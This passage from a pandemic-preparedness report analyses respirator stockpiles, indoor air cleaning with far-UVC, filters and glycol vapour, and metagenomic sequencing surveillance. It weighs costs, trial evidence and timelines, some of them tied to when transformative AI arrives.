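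The Federation estimates a much lower chance of a pandemic, 4% to 11% or more over 20 years. At 4%, the cost per life saved rises to about $2 million if AI arrives early. Storage, delivery and new filters would add to this. But American agencies often value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the stockpile would still be good value for the government even if AI arrived early and nobody ever attacked.

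The masks would also be useful before the next pandemic. Inspectors in Washington state are examining two dairy farms after a death from bird flu, and state officials have stressed respiratory protection (Occupational Health & Safety, *Washington Highlights PPE Requirements Following Bird Flu Death*, 2026). Workplaces could also use their masks during wildfires and influenza outbreaks. Workers would then already know how to put them on, and someone would notice if any were missing.

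### Signs that a stockpile would fail

Before Covid-19, millions of the N95s in Canada's stockpile had expired, and nobody had replaced them (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). The auditor general later found that the public health agency did not track the age or expiry date of some items and had no process for deciding how much to hold, according to CTV News' *Decades-long issues with PPE supply sent feds scrambling at onset of pandemic*. On 29 October 2026, the auditor general again reported weaknesses in the agency's management of its medical stockpile.

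Snyder-Beattie initially said that the American stockpile's N95s were also out of date and had broken elastic, but later corrected this. The main problem was that there were too few masks. An inspector who checked only expiry dates would have missed the shortage, so an audit should also compare the number of usable masks with the number of workers who need them.

A funder should ask for the results of NIOSH's sampling tests every year and treat missing records as a failure. Delivery should also be tested with an unannounced drill, in which the organisers could pick 1,000 critical workers in one county and count how many are wearing a mask 24 hours later. If fewer than half are, money should go to workplace caches before anyone buys more masks for a central warehouse.

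The same drill can test fit by measuring particles inside and outside each mask. If well over 10% of workers fail, the stockpile needs other sizes or models. If no critical workers outside hospitals have tried on the stockpiled model, a planner should lower the 12% estimate without waiting for a drill.

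## Cleaning indoor air with far-UVC, filters and vapours

Most people don't own a respirator, and workers who wear one have to take it off to eat. Clean air protects everyone in a room. People spend about 90% of their time indoors, so buildings that quickly removed viruses from the air could slow a pandemic before anyone detected it.

A funder can work towards cleaner indoor air slowly, by getting equipment into ordinary buildings over many years, or quickly, by preparing measures that people could set up within days of an emergency. Both strategies use the same few methods.

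### Equivalent air changes

Engineers describe ventilation by how many times an hour it supplies a room's volume of outdoor air. Lamps and filters supply no outdoor air, so engineers convert their effect into *equivalent air changes per hour*, the amount of virus-free ventilation that would lower the concentration of live virus equally. In a well-mixed room, the concentration settles at

*C* = *E* / (*V* × *A*)

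where *E* is the number of infectious particles that people breathe out each hour, *V* is the room's volume and *A* is the total number of equivalent air changes per hour. If someone breathes out 600 infectious particles an hour in a room of 100 cubic metres, two air changes leave three particles in each cubic metre. Twelve air changes leave 0.5, one sixth as many. Ten more would only lower the concentration to about 0.3, so the first few matter most.

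People sitting close together benefit less from air cleaning, because they inhale some of each other's breath before it mixes with the rest of the air. If half of a person's exposure to a pathogen comes this way, going from two air changes an hour to 12 cuts their total exposure by 42% instead of 83%.

Air cleaning also prevents a smaller share of infections when the pathogen is very contagious. In the standard model, someone who inhales *d* infectious doses on average has a 1 − *e*⁻ᵈ chance of infection. Cutting 0.3 doses to 0.05 lowers that chance by 81%, from 26% to 5%. The same sixfold cut from three doses to 0.5 lowers it by 59%, from 95% to 39%.

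### How the methods work

A HEPA filter catches 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, the hardest size to catch, and a higher share of larger and smaller ones. But it cleans only the air that a fan pushes through it. The review *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory test in which one air change through a HEPA filter removed 85% of coronavirus particles and seven removed 99.97%.

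Ultraviolet light inactivates viruses without removing them. Ordinary germicidal lamps emit light at 254 nanometres, which can burn skin and eyes, so installers aim it across the top of the room and rely on moving air to carry viruses up to it. Far-UVC lamps can shine directly on people because proteins absorb far-UVC so strongly that little of it gets through the dead outer layer of the skin. A virus is at least a hundred times thinner than that layer, so the light passes through it. In rats' eyes, far-UVC reaches only the outermost cells of the cornea, which the eye sheds within a day or two, according to *Ocular safety of 222‐nm far‐ultraviolet‐c full‐room germicidal irradiation*.

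Triethylene glycol, a liquid that theatres use in fog machines, inactivates airborne pathogens by drying them out. Its vapour is usually invisible at the concentrations needed.

| Method | Equivalent air changes per hour in tests | Equipment price | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable HEPA cleaner | 10 in a room 15 feet square | Varies widely | Noise |
| Home-made filter box with a fan | 20–28 in the same room | Under $100 | Noise and bulk |
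| Upper-room ultraviolet | 24 in hospital rooms | $900–1,600 per fixture | Needs high ceilings |
| Far-UVC | 35 in a test chamber | $500–2,500 per lamp | Little long-term safety evidence |
| Glycol vapour | 9–17 in ventilated spaces | Under $300 for 600 square feet | Few modern studies in people |

These results are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different rooms and test particles. The far-UVC figure is for airborne bacteria, with the lamps kept within the stricter of two exposure limits. Brighter lamps reached 184 air changes in the same chamber.

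Some published figures are much higher. According to slides on the website of the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, far-UVC removed over 99% of an airborne mouse virus from an occupied room where staff clean mouse cages. Lerner and colleagues cite 2,960 equivalent air changes for a test with the same virus in an occupied room. Such a number is of limited use to a planner because it depends partly on the room's existing ventilation. The same 99% reduction corresponds to 198 extra air changes in a room that already has two, and 990 in a room that has ten.

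### Skin, eyes and ozone

The two main exposure limits for far-UVC differ widely. Over eight hours, the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) allows 23 millijoules per square centimetre at 222 nanometres, the usual wavelength. ACGIH, an American association of workplace-health specialists, allows 160 for the eyes and 480 for the skin. The stricter limit still permitted 35 air changes in the chamber, more than a typical operating theatre gets. Far-UVC could therefore be useful under the current limits.

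Evidence on long-term exposure is reassuring but limited. Six eye doctors who worked under far-UVC for an average of 6.7 hours a week had no ill effects after a year. Hairless mice that received 400 millijoules a day, five days a week, for 66 weeks showed none of the DNA damage most closely linked to skin cancer. But another study found minor skin damage, detectable only with laboratory techniques, in mice after eight weeks at a much lower dose. In *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies*, Görlitz, Justen and colleagues call for long trials at high doses. Those trials matter most for a severe pandemic, when people might want to turn the lamps up.

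Poorly made lamps are a more immediate concern. A lamp without a good optical filter also emits wavelengths that are more harmful. *Far-UVC* (2024) warns that an installer who measures only total brightness and applies the 222-nanometre limit could overexpose people. *Risks of using far-UVC radiation for disinfection in the presence of people* (2023), from Germany's radiation protection commission (SSK), adds that workers who are unusually sensitive to ultraviolet may need extra protection even within the limits.

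Far-UVC also turns some of the oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with scented cleaning products to form fine particles. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of this in a poorly ventilated conference room. It reports no significant change with one lamp, the number the manufacturer recommends for a room that size. With four stronger lamps, which gave about 20 times as much light, ozone rose to between 5 and 10 parts per billion above the level in the lounge outside.

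The averages suggest that even the single lamp may have added a little ozone. The room's ozone level was 3.4 parts per billion below the lounge's with the lamp off and 0.6 below with it on, although outdoor ozone was also changing during the day. Better ventilation would reduce the build-up.

Glycol vapour appears to have a wide safety margin. ACGIH allows workers to breathe 10 milligrams per cubic metre, and researchers have inactivated viruses with as little as 0.012. Monkeys and rats that breathed saturated vapour for 12 to 18 months showed no harm. But some studies have linked heavy exposure to theatrical fog with irritated airways, so long-term use in schools or homes needs more study.

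### What happened to infections

Air cleaning has reduced infections much less in recent trials than the chamber results might suggest. The largest trial of portable filters randomly assigned 91 English care homes, with 1,158 participating residents, to use HEPA filters for a winter or to carry on as usual. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* reports no difference between the two groups in respiratory infections, antibiotic prescriptions, hospital stays or staff sickness.

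*Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units* (2026), based on interviews with staff, residents and relatives, reports that the researchers asked for the filters to run in sleep mode in bedrooms and on a low setting in shared rooms. On the low setting, a filter cleaned 160 cubic metres of air an hour, which adds 1.6 air changes an hour in a lounge of 100 cubic metres. If the lounge already had two air changes an hour, the concentration of virus would fall by 44%, but a resident who got half their exposure at close range would inhale only 22% less virus. These estimates assume that the filters stayed on the right setting, and some didn't. In one home, night cleaners wiping the touchscreens kept switching filters in the shared rooms to sleep mode.

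Joseph Allen of Harvard, quoted in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, says it is unclear how often the filters were on, though the university reports that homes followed the instructions well. Nobody measured the air, so the trial can't show whether the filters failed to clean it or residents caught infections in other ways. The trial is good evidence against buying filters and running them on quiet settings, but weak evidence about ten extra air changes. Planners should still consider that the researchers chose the quiet settings because they expected people to accept them.

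Four South Australian care homes had slightly fewer infections when upper-room ultraviolet lamps were on. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) reports 3.81 infections per zone in each six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off. This 9% reduction could be due to chance. A secondary analysis of the whole period found 0.32 fewer infections a week, and The Medical Republic's *UV light tech cuts respiratory infections in aged care* reported a cut of more than 12%. The lamps were only in common areas, so they could not prevent infections that residents caught in their bedrooms.

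The most striking far-UVC result is also the least reliable. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) compared ten Danish care homes without lamps with one that had them in common rooms and one that had them in both common rooms and bedrooms. After adjustment for age, infections treated in hospital were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms and 31% lower in the home with lamps in both places, though the 31% difference could easily be chance.

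More far-UVC should not protect people less. Each lamp group had only one home, so anything unusual about a building could produce such a result. Staff in the apparently successful home cleaned its common rooms daily, while staff in the other cleaned weekly. The count also included urinary infections, which clean air would do little to prevent. The researchers' listed affiliations include UV Medico, the company that made the lamps. The researchers call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

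One such trial is *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections (UVCinLTCs)*, in Nova Scotia. It randomly assigns groups of 18 to 36 residents to common areas with real or placebo lamps. It seems to have no published results yet.

Older studies were more encouraging. In a children's hospital in the early 1940s, wards with glycol vapour had 96% fewer colds over three winters, though other hospital trials had less clear results. Early upper-room lamps seemed to stop measles in schools, but later studies failed to repeat this, perhaps because the children still infected each other on school buses, where the air was not treated.

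*Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, a summary of research by the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, estimates that germicidal ultraviolet could reduce airborne spread by 30 to 75%. Given the results of the care-home trials, planners should assume an effect at or below the low end of that range until a trial with a high, measured rate of air cleaning shows fewer infections.

### Installing equipment in ordinary buildings

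Far-UVC has become cheaper. One older estimate put the cost of disinfecting 1,000 square feet at $10,000 to $20,000 a year. The Danish homes used five lamps in each common room of 78 square metres (about 840 square feet). At today's lowest price of $500 a lamp, five would cost $2,500. The lamps were on for about nine hours a day, so if they lasted 4,000 hours, they would need replacing after 15 months, and each room would cost about $2,000 a year. This is only a rough guide because lamps differ in output.

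Upper-room fixtures cost about $300 a year each, including upkeep, when bought in bulk, so they are the better buy wherever the ceiling is high enough. Lerner and colleagues recommend them for rooms where people spend much of the day, with fans to mix the air and some filtration or ventilation to remove pollutants. If the ceiling is too low, they suggest several portable or home-made filters. They would limit far-UVC and glycol to places that most people visit briefly, such as bars and stations, until there is better evidence on long-term exposure.

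The current type of far-UVC lamp may never cost less than about a third of today's price. Solid-state emitters could in principle be 20 times cheaper, but developing them will probably take five to ten years and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Advanced AI might shorten the design work, so a funder who expects such AI soon should postpone that research.

Few people buy far-UVC lamps without a recommendation from health agencies, which won't give one without evidence. In Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity argues that no company can afford to produce the evidence that cautious institutions demand. Blueprint is funding some of this research. UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025) describes about $1 million in Blueprint grants for testing far-UVC on the particles people exhale. Blueprint has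 also invited proposals for trials that measure infections. Several companies sell lamps, but there seems to be no public count of how many are in use.

Standards are developing slowly. ISO's *UV-C Devices* (2026), a final draft, would set exposure limits for ultraviolet devices in line with those of ICNIRP and ACGIH. ICNIRP's *Annual Report 2025* lists long-term exposure below 280 nanometres among the gaps ICNIRP wants to fill as it revises its laser guidelines.

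Savings from preventing colds and influenza could pay for much of this equipment. If 30 office workers each lose three days a year to respiratory infections, and half of those days are due to infections caught at work, the workplace infections account for 45 lost days, worth $9,000 at $200 a day. Two upper-room fixtures costing $600 a year would pay for themselves if they prevented 7% of the workplace infections, while a $2,000 far-UVC system would have to prevent 22%. The 9% difference in South Australia, if real, would justify the fixtures but not the far-UVC system, and an employer who bought the fixtures to reduce sick days would get the pandemic protection at no extra cost.

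### Preparing for an emergency

The United States already makes enough triethylene glycol each year to treat all its industrial floor space continuously, along with some of its homes. Most of the work would be redirecting that supply and finding machines to disperse it. If 30 million essential workers each need 100 square feet of treated space, they need three billion square feet. A dispenser that covers 10,000 square feet costs about $1,000, so the 300,000 required would cost $300 million. Enough liquid for six months, at retail prices and assuming ten-foot ceilings and 12 hours of use a day, would cost another $2 billion. It would be far cheaper to stockpile only the dispensers and sign contracts that let the government redirect industrial supplies of the liquid.

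Regulatory approval could also take time. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, tested a glycol product against airborne virus during the Covid-19 pandemic, but the product's emergency exemption covered only certain indoor spaces in six states. Officials could agree now on what evidence they would need to allow wider use.

Mirror bacteria would create a different problem, because they could drift in from outdoors. Pandemic planners therefore want instructions for turning a bedroom into a clean room with household materials. In an early test using only tape and towels, researchers reduced the number of the hardest-to-filter particles about 30-fold. The target for the end of 2027 is a published guide that lets untrained households achieve a 1,000-fold reduction for at least a week. That target covers particles up to 10 micrometres across, many of which are easier to filter, so the early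 result may be closer to it than the two figures suggest.

Running a filter inside the room won't be enough. If outdoor air leaks in at *L* air changes an hour and the filter provides *F*, then

indoor concentration / outdoor concentration = *L* / (*L* + *F*)

If outdoor air leaks in at half an air change an hour and the filter provides 15, the air indoors is 31 times cleaner than outside. Making it 1,000 times cleaner would take about 500 air changes an hour from the filter.

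Blowing filtered air into the room works better, because air then leaks outwards through the cracks. A makeshift filter that catches 99% of particles then reduces the particles in the room 100-fold. If the fan supplies two air changes an hour and a second filter inside the room adds 18, the reduction reaches 1,000-fold. The incoming air also lets people breathe safely in a room they have sealed with tape. But particles can get in whenever someone opens the door, so the tests need to include families going in and out.

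Families would also need a way to check that their clean room was working. A rough particle counter costs about $70, and a precise one can cost thousands. Planners want a sensor that can detect a 1,000-fold difference and either costs less than $1 to stockpile or has a tested plan for mass production. Developing the clean-room instructions might cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Anyone who left the room would still need a respirator.

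### What each strategy is worth

If airborne pathogens again account for 80% of expected deaths, half of their spread happens in treated buildings, and the equipment halves the spread there, a full building programme might prevent about 20% of deaths. Suppose it prevents 2% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, then adds three points a year until it reaches 20% in 2035. Emergency measures might prevent 5% if people have a one-in-four chance of using them in time and doing so prevents a quarter of airborne deaths. All these figures are guesses. The risk paths are the same as for respirators.

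| Strategy | Early arrival, period ends after 2029 (points averted) | Late arrival, period ends after 2036 (points averted) |
|---|---|---|
| Building programme | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Building programme, one year late | 0 | 0.54 |
| Emergency measures from 2028 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Emergency measures from 2029 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

Emergency preparation is clearly better if transformative AI arrives early, and it is cheap enough that a funder who expects late arrival should still pay for it. Someone who expects early arrival could also put existing filters and upper-room lamps in the canteens of power plants and waterworks.

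The building programme is worth more than twice as much as emergency measures if AI arrives late. It would also work against a pathogen that spreads for months without obvious symptoms, an advantage not included in the table, whereas nobody would start a fog machine or seal a bedroom until they knew about the danger. Like respirators, it would also help in natural pandemics. A foundation can't equip a country's buildings, but it can pay for the infection trials and long-term safety studies that would persuade others to do so. These should start now because AI can't speed them up much.

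### Signs that air cleaning is failing

The most important test would be a randomised trial that measured at least ten extra air changes in the rooms where people spent most of their day. If such a trial was large enough to detect a 20% fall in respiratory infections and found none, a planner should cut the 20% estimate for the building programme by at least half. If no such trial is under way by the end of 2027, results are unlikely before 2030, and a planner should assume the programme is running late.

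A planner shouldn't worry much if ICNIRP keeps its present exposure limit, since far-UVC lamps can do a lot within it. They should worry more if good safety studies come out and health agencies still haven't advised schools and employers on using the lamps by 2029. In that case, money for far-UVC should go to upper-room lamps and filters instead, which people need less persuading to adopt.

Inspectors can find badly used devices by visiting unannounced and checking which are on, at what setting, and how fast they clean the air. Kristensen and colleagues found a few of their lamps unplugged even during a trial. If more than a quarter of devices are off or turned down, the next ones bought should be quieter, have locked controls, and be fixed to the wall or ceiling.

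Planners should judge clean rooms by whether ordinary families can follow the instructions. If families still can't achieve a 100-fold reduction by the end of 2027, planners should consider shared shelters in larger buildings with professional filters. If by then no glycol producer has signed a supply contract and no regulator has said when it would allow emergency use, planners should assume the glycol plan will be worth nothing in 2028.

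## Detecting unknown pathogens by sequencing

Emergency defences are useful only after somebody notices an outbreak. The first to notice are usually doctors, when patients arrive with an illness they can't explain. This may take them weeks if the illness looks like influenza, and years if infected people feel well at first. Metagenomic sequencing could find such a pathogen before anyone falls ill.

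Health workers have tested sewage for disease since the 1930s, starting with polio (Center for Health Security, 2026). The standard method today is PCR, which copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is fast, cheap and sensitive, but somebody has to choose the pathogen beforehand, so health officials learn nothing about the ones they didn't choose, as Matus and Harrison (2026) point out in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*. Their company, Biobot, sells sewage testing and ran a metagenomic programme during the 2026 World Cup. PCR can even miss a pathogen that is on the list if the stretch it copies has mutated, and SecureBio's *Metagenomics* gives an example from the virus that causes Covid-19.

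Most public programmes still test for pathogens chosen in advance. CDC tests aircraft wastewater for selected pathogens and sequences only some of the positive samples. Britain collects sewage at 31 sites and tests it for 12 pathogens.

### From a sample to a suspicious sequence

In a metagenomic programme, a laboratory extracts all the DNA and RNA from a sample and breaks them into short fragments. A machine then reads millions or billions of these fragments. Software compares the *reads* with databases of known organisms and looks for anything that deserves attention.

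Some reads resemble a known dangerous virus without matching it exactly, which could mean that a relative has appeared. Others show signs of engineering, such as part of a human virus joined to DNA that laboratories use to carry genes. Analysts can also look for any sequence that keeps becoming more common. This is the most general approach, because a pandemic pathogen has to spread whatever its genome looks like. It is also difficult, because many harmless sequences in sewage rise and fall with the seasons.

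A single read covers only a tiny part of a genome, so analysts next try to reconstruct the surrounding sequence. SecureBio (2025) tested its reconstruction software on a coronavirus sequence joined to laboratory DNA and reported that the software did extremely well.

Sequencing would probably miss mirror bacteria, because it relies on natural enzymes that handle right-handed DNA, and the DNA of mirror bacteria would be left-handed. Finding these bacteria might require microscopes or mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass.

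### How many people must be infected first

One sewage sample can cover a million people without requiring them to do anything. But most of the genetic material in it comes from bacteria. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a study in which researchers could assign less than 0.6% of reads to viruses, even after filtering out solids and bacterial cells. Most viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants rather than people.

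SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* explains how to work out the amount of sequencing needed. Researchers compare past sewage data with health records to estimate *RA*(1%), the fraction of reads that come from a pathogen when 1% of people are infected. If analysts need *k* reads to recognise the pathogen and *p* per cent of people are infected, the total number of reads required is

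*N* = *k* / (*RA*(1%) × *p*)

Suppose *RA*(1%) is one in ten million and analysts need 100 reads from the pathogen to detect it. They must sequence one billion reads to find it when 1% of people are infected, and ten billion when 0.1% are. Ten billion reads cost about $13,000 at bulk prices, so sequencing that many every week would cost roughly $680,000 a year per site, or $20 million for 30 sites. A virus that left a tenth as many reads would cost ten times as much to find. The real numbers vary a lot between viruses. SecureBio found the Covid-19 virus easy to detect and cold viruses harder.

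Aircraft wastewater may be more cost-effective to sequence than city sewage, because human viruses made up a much larger share of its reads in an early comparison. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, notes that detection can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the viruses than on whose waste is sampled.

Nasal swabs avoid most of that background. SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* recommends them for respiratory viruses that leave few traces in sewage. The number of people swabbed limits detection. If a share *p* of people carry the virus in their noses, the chance that *n* swabs include at least one carrier is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. SecureBio's Boston programme was collecting 400 to 800 swabs a week in late 2025. A week's swabs would almost certainly include a carrier if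 1% of people carried the virus, but at 0.1% the chance is only 33 to 55%. Raising it to 95% would take about 3,000 swabs a week.

Sequencing blood could reveal infections that might not appear in wastewater or nasal swabs. Justen (2025), in *Advancing Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, reanalysed public blood-sequencing data to measure how much viral material it contained. SecureBio considers blood a high priority, after wastewater and swabs.

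### How much warning it gives

If infections double every three days, going from 0.1% of the population to half takes nine doublings, or 27 days. Going from 1% to half takes 17 days. Spread slows as fewer people remain to be infected, which adds about three days to each figure.

These periods begin when somebody collects the sample, but nobody can act until the results arrive.

| Share infected when the sample is taken | Days until half are infected | Days left if results take 14 days | If they take 7 | If they take 3 |
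|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 37 | 23 | 30 | 34 |
| 0.1% | 27 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| 1% | 17 | 3 | 10 | 14 |

Infections double in three days and grow 25-fold in 14, so cutting the turnaround from 14 days to three gains as much time as making the method 13 times as sensitive, and is probably cheaper. Weekly sampling can add up to another week of delay.

For a fast and deadly disease, though, sequencing may add little to what doctors would notice anyway. In the United States, 0.1% of the population is 340,000 people. Two weeks before reaching that number, the outbreak would have infected about 13,000. If 2% of them became severely ill within two weeks, hospitals would have around 270 unexplained cases by the time sequencing found the pathogen. Doctors would probably notice that many in one city, but they might miss them if they were scattered across the country in flu season.

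### Infections that spread silently

HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised it in the 1980s, because severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear. An airborne virus with a similar delay could infect much of the world before anyone knew it was dangerous.

Suppose infections double every 30 days and nobody falls ill for two years. About 18 months after the first infection, 0.1% of Americans would have the virus. The first patient would fall ill six months later, when 21 million people are infected, and half the country would be infected three months after that. Detecting the virus at 0.1% would give nine months' warning before half the country is infected, so saving 11 days in the laboratory would hardly matter.

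The warning would be shorter if people shed the virus only in their first week of infection. When infections double every three days, about 80% of all infections so far occurred in the past week, compared with 15% when they double every 30 days. The slower outbreak would therefore need about five times as many total infections as the faster one to produce the same signal, which would shorten the nine-month warning by ten weeks. The main argument for sequencing still holds, because the alternative is to wait for people to fall ill.

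### What existing programmes have achieved

The most ambitious public results come from CASPER, an American network of laboratories that sequence sewage. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites over two years. SecureBio Detection, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, is one of CASPER's main partners. Another network, Lungfish (2026), reports weekly sampling at 30 sites in 11 states and passes its results to health departments.

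SecureBio (2026) says in its March update that CASPER detected measles when there was a single known case among more than a million people. It has since detected measles a total of 21 times. One case in a million is a thousandth of the 0.1% target, but this doesn't show that the network can reliably find infections that rare, because nobody has counted how many measles cases it missed. An unfamiliar virus would also take more reads to recognise than measles, which takes only a few because its genome is well known.

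Deep sequencing can find pathogens that nobody was looking for. A review on PREreview describes a study of 78 weekly sewage samples, each with about 1.1 billion reads. In spring 2024 the researchers found the strain of H5N1 bird flu then spreading among American dairy cattle. PCR results explained less than half of the variation in their counts of the Covid-19 virus.

CASPER's fastest result took seven days, for a measles sample collected on 9 March 2026. SecureBio usually took 14 days when the OpenAI Foundation later gave it $17.2 million to cut that to three days within a year. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from better transport and automation rather than new research. It also plans to collect swabs in three more cities and sequence 80 billion read pairs a week, which would be enough for eight sewage sites at the depth in the example above. Its laboratory could already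 process more samples, but the sequencing supplies cost too much.

Britain has concentrated on hospital patients. The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) reports that 18 NHS sites are setting up metagenomic testing for severe respiratory illness. The tests take seven hours on average to give a diagnosis, compared with two or three days for standard tests. Eight large hospital sites send data to a national platform, which found a suspected cause of disease in over 90% of about 900 samples last winter. Patients benefit directly, so the programme has a reason to continue between pandemics. But it can't detect a silent infection until people become ill enough to go to hospital. Britain plans to pilot wider sampling of sewage and air.

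*Testing wastewater for public health*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends open-ended sequencing for discovery and targeted sequencing to follow priority pathogens quickly.

### Whether $100 million a year is enough

By the end of 2027, pandemic planners aim to be able to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world would be infected. They think initial programmes could achieve this for less than about $100 million a year.

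A proposal published by IFP arrives at a similar figure, $100 million a year, for the United States alone. It would spend $44 million on swabbing travellers at 20 airports, $10 million on aircraft wastewater at six, and $26 million on patient samples that had tested negative for known pathogens. The rest would pay for better analysis. According to the proposal's simulations, swabbing would detect a respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers were infected, and testing aircraft wastewater would detect a different set of pathogens before 0.04% were infected. Results would take one or two days.

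That budget is plausible partly because CDC already collects the samples. Collection is expensive. The existing American sewage network, which mainly looks for listed pathogens, received over $500 million between 2021 and 2024. Airport samples cover countries with many direct flights to the United States better than the rest of the world. A hundred million dollars could probably buy a good American system, but other governments would also have to pay for a global one that met the planners' target.

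The proposal allows two to three years for construction. CDC has requested 2027 funding for a "Biothreat Radar" that includes metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. The United States is unlikely to have such a system by the end of 2027, because that is only 13 months away and the work is still largely at the request stage.

### Detection and concealment with better AI

As SecureBio sequenced more samples, it risked having more flagged reads than its reviewers could check. It now gives flagged reads to AI models, along with a search tool and instructions for judging them, which has cut human review by about 80%. Future models could recognise a dangerous protein that doesn't resemble anything in the databases by predicting what it does.

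AI could also help an attacker make a genome look unfamiliar, just as it has helped disguise sequences from the software that screens DNA orders. Searches for relatives of known viruses are the most vulnerable to this. Searches for sequences that are becoming more common are much less vulnerable, because a pathogen has to spread to cause a pandemic.

Another advantage for defenders is that they can keep improving their software and search old data again after an attacker has settled on a design and released it. To stay undetected, the attacker also has to evade every kind of search in every kind of sample. But much detection software is public, so attackers can study it. Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, a call for research proposals offering up to $5 million, asks grantees to plan how they will disclose any weaknesses they find.

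On balance AI should favour detection, provided that somebody keeps collecting samples. Better software can't find a virus that nobody sequenced.

### From a warning to a decision

The first step after a warning is to look for a harmless explanation. In November 2025, CASPER found mumps virus with an unusual genome in sewage downstream from an international airport. The genome exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so the virus probably came from a recently vaccinated traveller. An unfamiliar sequence could also come from an animal, food or laboratory contamination.

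If no such explanation fits, scientists can design a PCR test for the new sequence and use it on the original sample and on samples from other sites. PCR is well suited to this stage because the target sequence is now known and many laboratories can run the test. Blueprint calls for methods that confirm a suspicious sequence within 24 hours. Health workers then have to find infected people, perhaps by sampling smaller sections of the sewer system, and learn whether the infection is harmful.

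That last step is hardest for the silent infections that sequencing is best at finding, because the first people identified may be healthy. Officials might have to ask for expensive precautions based only on a genome and some animal experiments.

SecureBio can't order precautions, so it reports what it finds to a partner or health department. In the United States, most powers to isolate people or close schools belong to states and local governments. The CDC advises them, and the federal health secretary can declare an emergency. Britain is more centralised. When hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in April 2026, the UK Health Security Agency led a response that included contact tracing and a mobile laboratory on Saint Helena, but that virus was already known and had already made people ill.

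When sewage testing has warned of measles, local officials have sent staff and promoted vaccination. They could act quickly because they already had a vaccine and knew what to do. Nobody has an equivalent plan for an unknown sequence, and Blueprint lists what should trigger further investigation as a question that still needs research.

Agreeing on actions for different levels of confidence would help. A confirmed but unexplained sequence could trigger testing at every site and an alert to hospitals. Evidence that the pathogen was spreading between people could be enough to start vaccine design and move respirators from warehouses to workplaces. Closing schools should require evidence of serious harm.

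Cheap precautions make sense even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose distributing a $500 million respirator stockpile would save 60,000 lives in a real pandemic, and the government values preventing a death at $10 million. Distribution would be worthwhile if the chance of a real pandemic were about one in 1,200, even if every mask were then thrown away. But officials would rarely act on such a small chance without a rule agreed beforehand, and they could reasonably worry that repeated false alarms would make people ignore a real one.

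If a sample taken when 0.1% of the population is infected takes 14 days to produce a result, and officials take another week to decide how to respond, only six days remain before half the population is infected. With a three-day turnaround and a one-day decision, 23 days would remain.

### Paying for it every year

Suppose silent infections account for 10% of expected deaths, and a good system with a response ready would prevent 30% of these. It would also prevent perhaps 3% of other deaths by giving a little more warning. Total expected deaths would then fall by about 6%. These figures are guesses, and without an agreed response the reduction could be close to zero. The table uses the high risk path for early arrival and the middle path for late arrival.

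| When the system and response are working | Early arrival, period ends after 2029 (points averted) | Late arrival, period ends after 2036 (points averted) |
|---|---|---|
| From 2028 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| From 2029 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| From 2030 | 0 | 0.29 |
| From 2029, but closed after 2031 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

A one-year delay in setting up a surveillance network is a serious problem if transformative AI arrives early, but losing funding is the greater danger if it arrives late. The network stops giving warnings as soon as people stop collecting samples, whereas stockpiled respirators are still there after a budget cut. Restarting the network takes time because analysts need months of data from each site to learn what is normal there.

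The American sewage network illustrates this danger. The Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reports that Congress had never given it dedicated, non-emergency funding and that it was running on unspent Covid-19 money. Public health organisations asked for at least $120 million to keep it going. Senators from both parties support a bill to expand it, and Health Secretary Kennedy has told Congress he wants more wastewater surveillance. However, Congress gave CDC's sequencing programme its first increase since 2023, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Applauds Congress for Supporting Science in FY26 Funding*. CASPER depends largely on philanthropy, especially from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

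The strongest financial argument for stable funding is the risk of natural pandemics. RAND estimated that the sewage network could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic like Covid-19, or about $510 billion for 340 million Americans. At a 2.7% yearly chance of such a pandemic, the expected benefit is almost $14 billion a year. Even if RAND's estimate were 50 times too high, the expected benefit would be more than twice the $120 million requested.

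Someone who expects transformative AI soon should pay to speed up existing laboratories and help health departments agree on a response, since both could be finished in 2027. Someone who expects it late should put more effort into securing permanent government funding, because foundations can keep a pilot running for a few years but are a poor source of money for a program that must never stop.

### Testing the alarm

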